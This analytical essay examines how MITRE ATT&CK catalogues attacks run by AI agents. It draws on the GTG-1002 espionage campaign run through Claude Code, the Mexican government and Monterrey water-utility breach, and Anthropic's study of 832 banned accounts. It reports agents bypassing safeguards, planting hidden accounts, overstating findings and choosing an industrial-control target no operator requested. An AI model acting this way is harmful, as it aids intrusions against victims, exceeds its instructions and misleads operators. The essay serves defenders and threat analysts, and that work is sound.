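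Elastic describes the new tactics as divided by the adversary's intent, but an analyst can often tell them apart without knowing what the attacker was thinking, by checking whether the security software still works. The result is the same if an AI agent shut the software down and the person who set the goal never thought about it. On this point, the split supports the reply that ATT&CK describes behaviour.

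### Who decides, and how long it takes

MITRE's staff decide what goes into ATT&CK, but many of the ideas come from outside. MITRE credits dozens of contributors to version 19, mostly from security companies and large firms. One of them is Blake Strom, who helped design ATT&CK at MITRE and now works at Microsoft. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre that works with companies, has also prepared some of the larger additions. For example, it studied whether ATT&CK should cover attacks on containers, the sealed packages in which many cloud programs run.

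MITRE has a rule that ATT&CK entries follow real attacks. It applied this rule fairly strictly to network equipment in version 8, concentrating on older devices with proprietary operating systems because it had seen few accounts of attacks on newer ones. It was more flexible about the cloud. Few companies had published reports of cloud intrusions, but demand for cloud coverage was overwhelming, so MITRE went ahead with technique ideas that came almost entirely from contributors. The rule is therefore unlikely to keep out AI agents, whose use in real attacks is already on record.

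On 25 February 2026, MITRE (2026) announced an Advisory Council for ATT&CK. Two of its twelve members work at MITRE. The others come from companies such as Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike, from the American government's cybersecurity agency, and from Purdue University, represented by Gene Spafford, who analysed the Morris worm. The Council advises on strategy, content and quality standards but has no authority over the catalogue, so MITRE would still decide whether ATT&CK records the controller.

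The wait for an entry has varied enormously:

| Attack | First public report | Matching entry in ATT&CK | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of Code Spaces' cloud systems | 2014 | Cloud platforms, October 2019 | About five years |
| Malicious updates from SolarWinds | December 2020 | Supply-chain sub-technique, July 2020 | None |
| Operation AkaiRyū, an espionage campaign | 18 March 2025 | Campaign, 28 April 2026 | 13 months |
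| GTG-1002, in which an AI agent chose most of the steps | November 2025 | Campaign, 28 April 2026 | Five months |

The cloud figure somewhat overstates MITRE's delay, since ATT&CK was not public in 2014. In the other cases, part of the delay comes from MITRE now publishing only two main releases a year, so even a finished entry can wait six months. But this doesn't fully explain the delay for AkaiRyū. Someone had retrieved the original report for the ATT&CK entry by 22 May 2025, yet version 18 came out that October without the entry. Four cases can't establish a trend, but GTG-1002 shows that MITRE can record a new kind of attack fairly quickly when it fits an existing type of entry.

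### What a record of the controller would cost

The least disruptive changes were those that users could ignore. When MITRE introduced Campaigns, it did not change the existing types of entry. Industrial Cyber's *MITRE ATT&CK v12 comes with Campaigns, Detections, updates for enterprises, mobiles, ICS* reports that older software should continue to work, but without the new information. New techniques disrupt little for the same reason, and nobody had to relabel old incidents when version 19 added techniques for AI-assisted work.

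In 2024 MITRE was still adding old incidents to ATT&CK as Campaigns, according to Industrial Cyber's *MITRE unveils ATT&CK v15 with upgraded detections, analytic format, cross-domain adversary insights*. These included Triton, a 2017 attack on industrial safety equipment.

Sub-techniques and the Defense Evasion split were the disruptive changes, because both altered labels that people were already using. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense created *ATT&CK Sync* in response to "widespread difficulties" in keeping internal systems up to date with new versions. Its *Get in Sync with ATT&CK* (2025) lists Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft among the partners in upgrading the Sync tools, so even very large companies found the problem worth some effort.

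MITRE could record the controller in several ways, the worst of which would be to give every technique a human version and an agent version. That would double the number of labels to 1,412, and analysts would often have no evidence for choosing between the two versions. A single new technique for attacks run by an AI agent would be easy to add, but listing it among a Campaign's other techniques would not show which of them the agent had selected.

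A better place would be the link between a Campaign and each technique. ATT&CK has no field for who or what chose an attack's steps, but MITRE could add an optional one there, with the values "person", "script", "planning program", "AI agent" and "unknown". MITRE has made similar additions before. In 2019 it added written descriptions to the links between groups and software, and in 2021 it added a field for the person or organisation that produced the current version of each entry.

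Software that did not recognise the new field could ignore it, as older software ignored Campaigns. Finding the evidence to fill it in would be harder, and for most intrusions contributors would probably have to enter "unknown". GTG-1002 is an exception because the attackers used Anthropic's service, so the company could see the instructions as well as the actions.

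## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, which can run commands and use other software. Over the next ten days, it mapped an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded. It banned the accounts, informed the authorities, and told the affected organisations where it thought appropriate.

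Anthropic could follow the agent's work against every target, but it could not see anything that the group did without Claude.

### How the group divided the work

The group built a framework of programs around Claude Code that could keep an attack going for days. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, describes an operator entering a target and clicking a button. Several copies of Claude Code then worked on several targets at once. They used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to other software, to operate a web browser and run security tools. Most of the tools were open-source programs that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group had to bypass Claude's safeguards to get this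 help.

People chose the targets and approved the riskier steps. Ordinary code in the framework tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next. Within each phase, Claude decided what to scan, which flaws to pursue and where to try each stolen password or key.

Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. It bases this on the pace, number and pattern of requests. It also gives timings for two examples. In the first, the agent spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw in a target's systems, writing code to exploit it, breaking in and looking around, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In the second, the agent spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to take. The operator's share of the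 time in these examples is about 1% to 14%.

These figures apparently leave out the work people did to build the framework, which Klein called the hardest part. He thought the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

They also measure labour rather than control. An operator who spends two minutes approving a break-in does little of the work but decides whether it happens. Anthropic names three such decisions: whether to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take and keep. In a shorter announcement under the same title, Anthropic says there were perhaps four to six critical decisions for each target. Klein said that after Claude listed a target's systems, a person reviewed the list before Claude started testing them.

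The agent also made some serious choices on its own. In the database example, it created a hidden account to get back in later, several steps before the operator reviewed anything. Guru and colleagues add that it changed its approach when it found unexpected systems, such as a process for signing container images. This change of approach is the best evidence that the agent was choosing steps and not just following a sequence the group had written in advance.

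### Speed and false findings

At its busiest, the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's announcement first said thousands per second, but the company corrected it the next day. Anthropic treats the agent's pace as proof that it was working by itself, but speed alone cannot distinguish an agent from a script. Anthropic's better argument is that the agent took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

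Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to do nothing on one Chinese holiday. An agent can work all night, but this one had to wait for the operators' approval, which may be why its activity followed their schedule. Klein also said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that its targets would interest China's Ministry of State Security. Investigators used clues like these long before AI agents existed, and the clues were still available when the group delegated work to one. However, Anthropic took the working hours from its own usage logs, and a single victim would have seen much less of the activity.

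Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have credentials that turned out not to work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

False findings can also get into an investigator's record. The agent kept detailed notes on the systems it had found, the credentials it had stolen and the progress of each attack, so that the group could resume work after an interruption or hand it to someone else. An investigator who recovered those notes could use them to reconstruct the intrusion, but would need to check them against the victim's logs. If the notes wrongly listed an administrator password as working, for example, the investigator might record Valid Accounts (T1078) for a sign-in that never succeeded.

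### What Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic's report contains no file hashes, addresses or domains that another company could search for, and it does not name the open-source tools or give ATT&CK labels. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained no actionable intelligence and that defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist known as djnn, who asked how an emergency response team was supposed to identify an AI agent in its network. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. His accusation is about Anthropic's motives and is not evidence of what the group did.

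Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators of compromise privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to make them public. This partly answers the criticism, since those organisations could search their networks, but it doesn't help companies without such an agreement or anyone who wants to check Anthropic's conclusions. The news site BleepingComputer reports, in an article copied in the AI Incident Database, that its requests for technical information went unanswered. SC Media notes that Anthropic did not explain how it had attributed the campaign to China and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution.

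Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks. But she noted that outsiders still did not know how the chains of agents operated, where the model had made things up or how often people had stepped in. File hashes and addresses would not have answered these questions. Hashes of widely used open-source tools would also have matched the copies that legitimate testers run. Defenders would have needed prompts and examples of failures to learn how the agent chose its steps.

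Other companies had recently published more. In October 2025, OpenAI mapped malicious uses of its models to ATT&CK, and the security company Volexity released indicators for UTA0388, a group it believed had links to China and used language models. Volexity inferred the use of models from the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and from some nonsensical decisions, but acknowledged that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. Outsiders can therefore sometimes tell that a model was involved, but it is considerably harder to work out which steps the model chose.

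Anthropic has since become more open. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 onwards and, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, includes snippets of malicious code and prompts.

### The 26 entries in MITRE's record

MITRE's record of the campaign, C0062, relies on the little that was public. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns* changelog shows that it cites only Anthropic's two accounts from November 2025. In August 2026, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* had 26 entries, each consisting of a technique or sub-technique and a sentence about how the group used it:

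| Part of the attack | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting the target | 5 | Vulnerability Scanning (T1595.002) |
| Preparing servers, tools and documents | 5 | Exploits (T1587.004) |
| Getting in and using accounts | 3 | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) |
| Keeping access | 1 | Local Account (T1136.001) |
| Stealing credentials | 1 | Credentials In Files (T1552.001) |
| Exploring the network | 6 | Network Service Discovery (T1046) |
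| Collecting data | 4 | Databases (T1213.006) |
| Taking data out | 1 | Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) |

The MITRE ATT&CK labels cover most of what Anthropic described, from the first scan to the theft of data, but none shows that an agent chose the steps. The closest is Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007), which MITRE defines as getting access to generative AI tools to help with an attack, so it would also apply to a group that used a chatbot to draft one phishing email.

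The sentences beside the labels do mention delegation. In 22 of the 26, the adversary gets Claude Code to do something. Fourteen use the phrase "used Claude Code to", and the others use "tasked", "utilized", "leveraged" or "configured". MITRE doesn't say whether these verbs differ in meaning, and they are probably just variations in style. Only the entry for Automated Collection (T1119) specifies that the agent worked "without human direction". Anthropic described how the agent explored networks and tested credentials in much the same way, so searching C0062 for that phrase would miss most of the delegated work.

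MITRE's wording is sometimes wrong about who or what acted. According to Anthropic's report, Claude used stolen credentials to sign in to internal databases, logging systems and other services. MITRE's entry for Valid Accounts lists the same services but attributes the sign-ins to "the adversary" and doesn't mention Claude. The next entry, for the sub-technique Local Accounts, describes the adversary using Claude Code to test credentials. A careful reader of both entries would conclude that people signed in and the agent did the testing. MITRE's staff may not have intended this contrast. The description is free text, so nothing in the format required the entries to be consistent.

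### Where the two mappings differ

Guru and colleagues published some details of Anthropic's own mapping in June 2026, as part of their study of banned accounts. MITRE could not have used it in April. The two differ in ways that matter to defenders:

| | MITRE's C0062 | Anthropic's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 26 entries | 30 techniques across 13 tactics |
| Source | Anthropic's two public accounts | Anthropic's investigation of the accounts |
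| Moving between systems | No technique under Lateral Movement | Remote Services: SSH (T1021.004) and Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) |
| Preparing data for removal | Local Data Staging (T1074.001) | Includes Archive Collected Data (T1560) |
| Final download | "Over Claude", after a person's review | By `curl`, a file-transfer program, under a person's direction |

The most surprising difference is that MITRE's summary of the campaign lists lateral movement among the things the group made Claude Code do, but none of the 26 entries belongs to that tactic. The sentence about signing in to internal databases and other services describes the behaviour, but it is labelled Valid Accounts, which does not come under Lateral Movement. A defender filtering campaigns by tactic for examples of intruders moving through a network would therefore miss this one.

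A missing detail in Anthropic's November report probably explains part of this. The report said that the agent used stolen credentials to reach other systems, but not how it connected. In June, Guru and colleagues explained that the agent had exploited a flaw in a public web server to relay commands into the victim's internal cloud systems. There it collected access tokens for cloud services and private keys for SSH, a common way of signing in to another machine and running commands. It then used these tokens and keys to move around the victim's cloud. MITRE's staff had no basis for choosing the SSH sub-technique in April, although they could perhaps have used its parent, Remote Services (T1021). ATT&CK already had suitable labels, so the gap in this record doesn't show a limit of the taxonomy.

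MITRE filed the group's servers under Compromise Infrastructure: Server (T1584.004). MITRE's *Compromise Infrastructure* (2020) defines that as breaking into servers that belong to someone else, and the other 15 examples on the page all involve websites or servers that attackers had taken over. But in its C0062 entry, MITRE says only that the group "operated" its servers, not that it broke into them. Anthropic's report mentions "dedicated penetration testing systems", and Guru and colleagues describe Claude Code running on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing.

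MITRE's *Acquire Infrastructure* (2020) seems a better match, because it covers attackers who buy, rent or set up servers. Its examples do not include C0062. Anthropic did not explain where the servers came from. The group might have stolen them, but nothing in either of Anthropic's accounts suggests that. The difference matters because there are other victims to warn if the servers were stolen, whereas investigators can ask the hosting company who paid if the group rented them.

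Some of the scouting labels are also doubtful. MITRE recorded the agent's map of a target's network under Gather Victim Network Information (T1590.004), which belongs to Reconnaissance, the tactic for gathering information to plan an attack. Anthropic also put the mapping in its reconnaissance phase, but its example comes from a network the agent had already entered, and the map included internal services. Mapping from inside a network is normally labelled Discovery in ATT&CK, and MITRE used Discovery labels for similar work elsewhere in the record. As a result, a reader cannot tell from the labels how much the agent knew before it broke in.

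MITRE classified the agent's notes under Generate Content (T1683), the technique for phishing lures and other written material. This technique also fits the notes only loosely, because they were meant for the group and its agents, not for deceiving anyone. The label also doesn't show why the notes mattered, which is that they let an attack continue after an interruption.

The two accounts of the final download may describe the same thing. The `curl` commands ran through the tools connected to Claude Code, and MITRE may have meant this by "over Claude". But MITRE's label, Exfiltration Over Web Service, would lead a defender to look for data going to an outside online service, whereas Guru and colleagues report that the data went to the attacker's machine.

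### Order, retries and approvals

Better evidence would fix most of these problems. Other information has no place in the record even when the evidence exists:

| Question | Labelled | Only in prose | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the actions be labelled? | Scanning, breaking in, stealing credentials, exploring and collecting data | Moving between internal systems | The order of actions, retries and failures |
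| Can the record show who or what chose them? | The group's access to an AI tool | "Used Claude Code to", "without human direction", and the review before data left | Decisions to change course, and the earlier human approvals |
| Do detection and sharing still work? | Techniques that defenders can already look for | The types of open-source tool | Signs that would distinguish the agent from a script or a person |

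MITRE's page lists the techniques alphabetically, so Exfiltration Over Web Service comes above the exploit that let the group in. The machine-readable version, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, gives each technique an identifier, a comment, a score and some display settings. Every score is 1, which means the group used the technique, and the score would be the same whether the group tried to sign in once or a thousand times.

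MITRE's records of campaigns run by people also leave out the order of steps and the number of attempts, and for many purposes that is fine. A company checking whether it can detect stolen credentials doesn't need to know that they were the group's ninth step. The omission matters more with an agent, because investigators can't study its habits or training as they would a person's and must look for its decisions in the sequence. For example, when Claude encountered the unfamiliar process for signing container images, its next step would show whether it was reacting to what it found or working through a list.

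C0062 also omits most of the human approvals. It includes a person's review of the agent's report before the data left, but not the approvals for breaking in and for using stolen credentials. Someone who relied on the record would think that people chose a target and then left the agent alone until the end. An optional field for the controller would not capture the missing approvals. For Exploit Public-Facing Application, the right value would be "AI agent", since Claude wrote and ran the code, but a person had approved the attack first. The record would need a second field for who authorised the step.

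Beaumont's argument implies that existing alarms for these tools should still work, which supports the reply that ATT&CK describes behaviour regardless of who chose it. The campaign is only weak evidence that the alarms did work. SC Media estimates that the group got into 10–17% of its targets, which could mean that existing defences worked or that the agent was not very good. Anthropic caught the campaign through its own monitoring of Claude and did not report whether any target's alarms went off.

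## The Mexican government breach, where the agent found a target nobody had named

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model to steal data from Mexican government bodies. One of the break-ins was at a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area. There Claude found software connected to the utility's industrial control systems, which run physical equipment such as pumps, and tried to get into it. The investigators said nobody had asked Claude to look for such systems.

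Most of the published evidence on the Mexican breach comes from outside the AI companies, whereas the evidence on GTG-1002 came mainly from Anthropic, because it held the logs. Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, recovered a large collection of material from the Mexican intrusions. It published a blog post on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Gambit also asked Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, to help examine the attack on the utility. In May, Dragos published a detailed report and a shorter article, *AI in the Breach*.

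### The stolen data and the number of victims

The attacker began with the federal tax authority, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools*. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* lists the National Electoral Institute and several state governments among the other victims, and reports that the attacker exploited at least 20 security flaws. Live Science quotes Gambit's figures, which include 195 million identities and 15.5 million vehicle registrations. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the identities presumably include duplicates, companies or people who have died.

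AI tools did most of the technical work, but Gambit found that the attackers broke into several of the organisations by hand (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

Published victim counts differ. In April, Gambit counted nine federal, state and municipal agencies. ThaiCERT, using an earlier account, counted at least ten victims, including a financial institution that Gambit may later have left out. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* gives 11 government organisations plus the utility.

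Counting the utility separately does not explain the difference. SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* lists the utility among the victims in Gambit's findings. Dragos counts three more organisations than Gambit if Gambit's nine include the utility, and two more if they don't. The companies may have counted differently, for example by treating a state government as one victim or as several departments, or Dragos may have included victims that investigators identified after April.

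### Inside the water utility

The attackers got into the utility's office network in January 2026. The operator, whoever was instructing Claude, then told it to gather intelligence across that network. Dragos describes Claude as the main technical executor. Claude planned the intrusion, wrote and ran the tools, and revised them when something failed. The GPT models processed the collected data and produced structured reports in Spanish.

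Claude's largest tool was a 17,000-line script with 49 modules for jobs such as mapping the network, collecting passwords and moving between machines. Dragos found nothing new in the methods, which were publicly available, but thinks Claude did in hours what would normally take days or weeks.

While exploring, Claude found a server running vNode, a gateway that passes data between industrial equipment and office software. Staff can monitor and control the equipment through vNode's web page. Claude worked out the server's purpose and judged it valuable because of its connection to critical infrastructure. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude then recommended the server as a priority target.

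Claude found that the web page relied on a single password. It read the manufacturer's documentation and drew up lists of likely credentials, some factory defaults and others specific to the utility. Two rounds of automated login attempts failed. The attacker then turned to stealing data elsewhere, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

ATT&CK has labels for most of these actions. Finding the server is Network Service Discovery (T1046), and the login attempts are a form of Brute Force (T1110). The exact sub-technique is less certain. Dragos calls the attempts a password spray, which in ATT&CK means trying a few common passwords against many accounts (T1110.003). If the page had only one password, Password Guessing (T1110.001) would fit better.

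ATT&CK has no technique for deciding that a server is worth attacking, whether a person or an agent decides. PRE-ATT&CK, the catalogue that MITRE retired in 2020, had a tactic called Target Selection, but neither of the tactics that replaced it covers the decision. This usually matters little, because an analyst can infer the choice from the attack that follows. In Monterrey, though, the attack doesn't show whether the operator or Claude chose the gateway as a target.

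### How far the evidence supports "without being asked"

Dragos has described Claude as more independent in some places than in others. On one page offering the detailed report, Dragos writes that the notable thing was what the AI did "without being asked". On another, it writes that an AI "autonomously identified, assessed, and targeted" industrial control systems. But *AI in the Breach* says that Dragos's investigations have not found attackers using autonomous AI to compromise or disrupt infrastructure.

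These statements are compatible if "autonomously" describes a choice Claude made while doing a job a person had given it. "Targeted industrial control systems" is still rather strong for an agent that never got past a gateway's login page. SecurityWeek's narrower claim, that the attacker did not specifically ask Claude to look for industrial systems, is easier to defend.

Investigators need the operator's instructions to establish even this. Dragos examined more than 350 items, mostly AI-written scripts. A script shows what Claude built but not necessarily what the operator had asked for. VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* says that the items also included interaction logs, which are much better evidence. But the attackers sent Claude Code more than 1,000 prompts during the wider campaign, according to ThaiCERT, and a request for industrial systems could be in a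 conversation that nobody recovered. The claim that the operator made no such request therefore depends on how complete the collection is.

The breadth of the operator's instruction also matters, because a request for intelligence on a whole network is, in a sense, a request about every server in it. Finding the gateway was therefore part of the job. Ranking it above other servers went beyond that request, unless the operator had also asked Claude to pick out valuable systems. Trying to log in went further still, and the evidence is weakest on this step. SecurityWeek says Claude recommended the password attack, which suggests the operator had a chance to read the recommendation, but neither SecurityWeek nor *AI in the Breach* reports whether the operator approved it. The operator may also have seen the first round fail before the second began.

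Dragos has weaker evidence for its claim about what the attacker knew. In *AI in the Breach*, it says that the attacker "did not demonstrate" meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, but on the page for the detailed report it says that the attacker had none. An experienced attacker who let Claude do the work might leave the same evidence. Dragos also sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that ordinary data thieves may now reach them. That is a reason to check its wording, though its caveats about autonomous AI go against that interest.

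The evidence indicates that Claude recognised the gateway and proposed attacking it during a general survey, and the investigators found no request for industrial systems. The evidence doesn't show that Claude attacked the gateway without the operator's knowledge.

### The operator's goal and Claude's

A record with a single space for the attacker's objective would combine several things that were different in Monterrey:

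| | In the Monterrey intrusion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's goal | Apparently to steal data | The thefts from other organisations, and the move to stealing data elsewhere after the logins failed |
| Task given to Claude | Gather intelligence across the office network | The material Gambit recovered |
| Claude's intermediate goal | Get into the vNode gateway | The credential lists and login attempts |
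| Outcome | No access to the control systems | Dragos found no sign of a breach there |

An analyst who inferred the objective from the login attempts would record an attempt to reach a city's water controls. A government might treat that as preparation for sabotage and respond far more forcefully than to data theft. Even knowing Claude's intermediate goal, the analyst could not tell what would have happened next, because an intruder could use the gateway to read data, look for another way into the network or interfere with equipment.

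People also exceed their instructions. Suppose a thief pays a locksmith to get into an office building and list what is in each room. The locksmith finds a safe, decides it must contain something valuable and tries several combinations. Saying that the thief had planned to rob the safe would be misleading, although the thief is still partly responsible. If the locksmith phones first and the thief says to go ahead, opening the safe becomes the thief's goal as well. The operator in Monterrey may have agreed to Claude's suggestion in the same way.

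The comparison is less helpful for predicting the next attack. A locksmith has interests of his own, such as keeping what is in the safe, and may have a history of trying safes, so investigators could record him as a separate attacker, as they do with ransomware affiliates. Claude presumably singled out the gateway because of its training and whatever the operator had told it about the job. Another person using the same model on another network might well get a similar suggestion. The choice may be better evidence of what Claude tends to do than of what this attacker wants, although a single case can't establish a tendency.

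Security teams often assess risk by starting with the groups known to attack their industry, and relatively few groups have targeted industrial control systems. Dragos argues that agents could lead the much larger number of ordinary network intruders to these systems. If so, a utility that plans only for groups that have targeted such systems before will underestimate how many intruders might try.

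### How the choice of target moved to the hackers

Several accounts attribute Claude's choice of target to the people using it. *AI in the Breach* itself opens by describing an adversary who used AI tools "to identify and target" an industrial environment, and explains only later that Claude made the connection. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) describes hackers using the models to plan and carry out an attack on the utility. It includes the attempt on the industrial systems but omits how they became a target.

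Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) goes further, stating that the attackers tasked Claude with analysing the manufacturer's documentation to produce lists of credentials. Dragos and SecurityWeek describe that research as Claude's own initiative. A reader of the Small Wars Journal version would conclude that the attackers had already chosen the gateway, though the wording may have been used only for convenience.

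The warnings are still useful to defenders because their advice applies whether a person or an AI agent chose the steps of the attack. CraftedSignal (2026), a service that publishes threat information, included a detection rule for commands that intruders often use to explore systems, and recommended requiring more than a password to log in. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from the water industry's information-sharing body, advised members to prioritise early detection because the attacker had found a route towards the industrial systems within hours.

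Clues to the attacker's identity need more care. Investigators named an earlier campaign Operation Honeybee after the author field of malicious Word documents, according to MITRE's list of campaigns. They also used information stored in the documents to judge that the attackers probably spoke Korean. In the Mexican case, Claude itself named its main script "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR", so the name is little help in identifying the operator. The language is a better clue, since SecurityWeek notes the consistent use of Spanish and the GPT models presumably wrote their reports for someone who could read it.

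Dragos found no overlap with any group it knew and gave the activity a temporary label, TAT26-12. The security company Trend Micro describes two campaigns in Latin America that used AI agents, one in Spanish and one in Portuguese. The Spanish-language campaign began in late 2025 and may be the one that Gambit investigated. Trend Micro thinks separate groups ran the two campaigns, mainly because of the languages, even though their tools and tactics were strikingly similar. One would expect such similarity if unrelated attackers used similar models for advice, but both groups also used popular open-source tools, which could explain much of it.

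Attackers' servers can provide evidence of a plan without relying on the agent's logs. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, used a shared security certificate to trace servers from a cluster of attacks it calls CL-CRI-1131. The web addresses on the certificate indicated which Mexican federal bodies the attackers intended to target. Such addresses could help establish an operator's goal, but only if a person chose them.

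### The campaign entry in ATT&CK version 20

MITRE added a Campaign for the Mexican intrusions in version 20, on 13 October 2026, more than seven months after Gambit's first post. Version 19 had come out only 18 days after Gambit's technical report, which left little time to include them. In the release notes, MITRE calls the case "an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure". This description omits the unprompted choice of target and the water utility. The same notes announce Campaigns about separate attacks on American water utilities.

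MITRE had called GTG-1002 "AI-orchestrated". "AI-assisted" suggests that people had more control in the Mexican breach, which is reasonable because they sent over 1,000 prompts and broke into some organisations by hand. But people chose the targets in the GTG-1002 campaign, whereas in Monterrey Claude proposed one that its operator had apparently not considered. An agent can therefore do a smaller share of the work and still have more influence over what gets attacked, and a single word for the degree of automation can't express both.

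MITRE's usual wording for Campaigns makes it easy to miss that Claude chose the target. When nobody has identified the attacker, the sentences beside the techniques refer to "threat actors". For example, "threat actors used Claude to try passwords on an industrial gateway" would be accurate, but most readers would assume that the threat actors had been looking for the gateway.

MITRE could prevent this in the description, where it already qualifies its claims about motives. For example, it says the goals of the espionage campaign C0017 are unknown, and it calls the targeting in attacks on Unitronics industrial controllers "seemingly opportunistic". For Monterrey, it could add that Claude singled out the gateway during a general survey and that investigators found no request to look for industrial systems. This would help human readers, but it wouldn't affect software that compares Campaigns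 by their techniques.

An optional field recording the controller would help only if MITRE could fill it in separately for each victim. A Campaign normally has one link to each technique, however many organisations the attackers used it against. If the attackers explored one agency's network by hand and Claude explored the utility's, the same link would need both "person" and "AI agent", and a reader couldn't tell which applied to the utility.

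## What 832 banned accounts showed, and how ATT&CK has changed

The GTG-1002 campaign and the Mexican breach are unusual cases. On 3 June 2026, Guru and colleagues published a broader study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They use it to argue that ATT&CK needs new categories for attacks that an AI agent runs. MITRE added several techniques involving AI in 2026, but these don't cover what Anthropic asked for.

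### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic summarised the activity it had seen from each account, picked out the behaviours in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations under 482 labels, covering all 14 tactics that ATT&CK then had. Guru and colleagues call the 482 labels techniques in one place and sub-techniques in another. The labels must include both, since even version 20 has only 227 techniques for company networks and 78 for mobile devices.

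Anthropic probably counted each technique roughly once per account, however often the account used it, because there are about 17 observations per account and the median account used 16 different techniques. On that basis, GTG-1002, whose agent made thousands of requests, contributed only about 30 observations. Counting this way is reasonable for comparing accounts, but it discards the order of steps and the number of attempts, as MITRE's campaign records do.

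An observation also doesn't mean that anyone used the behaviour against a victim. For example, Guru and colleagues report that 30.3% of the accounts used AI to write code for Process Injection (T1055), which hides malicious code inside a legitimate program. Someone who asked for the code and never ran it would get the same label as someone whose agent ran it on a company's network.

### How the risk score works

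Anthropic gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which it calls the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. The score is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What Anthropic assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the person's intent is, their technical skill, intelligence about them, and their efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could help with the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
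| Impact | 0–30 | The actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

"Vulnerability" here refers to the model, not to flaws in a victim's systems. Direct programming access to Claude and agentic tools such as Claude Code both get the most points for interface because they make attacks easier to automate.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any part makes the score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so that they would notice accounts with a zero in one part. Suppose someone with obvious criminal intent uses Claude to write working malware, but there is no sign that they have deployed the malware. The account might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. Multiplying gives zero, but adding gives 60, and Anthropic would want to know about this account before the malware reached anyone. Adding also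 catches an inexperienced user with no bad intent who accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself.

The drawback is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It measures how much attention Anthropic thinks an account deserves.

### Which accounts scored highest

Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of these accounts, 574 used it for Develop Capabilities (T1587), nearly always to write malware, and 64.7% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 used it to move between systems inside a network. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues found that no other technique predicted a high score as well. Stealing passwords from an operating system and installing web shells, which let an intruder run commands through a web server, were also far more common among the highest-scoring accounts.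 Guru and colleagues conclude that the important change comes when an attacker who used AI only to prepare starts using it inside someone's network.

The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Over the same period, Account Discovery (T1087) became 8.9% more frequent and Develop Capabilities 12% less frequent, which fits a move towards live intrusions. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the higher scores. Improvements in Claude may also have contributed, because a more capable model can give more help with the same request, and the vulnerability part of the score awards points for that help.

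The number of techniques was only weakly correlated with the score (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation in scores. Technical skill had a similarly weak correlation, 0.28, with the rest of the score.

GTG-1002, the most extreme example, received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. An analyst who ranked attackers by technique count would have had no reason to single out this group. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the scaffolding that let Claude Code link the stages of the attack and decide what to do next.

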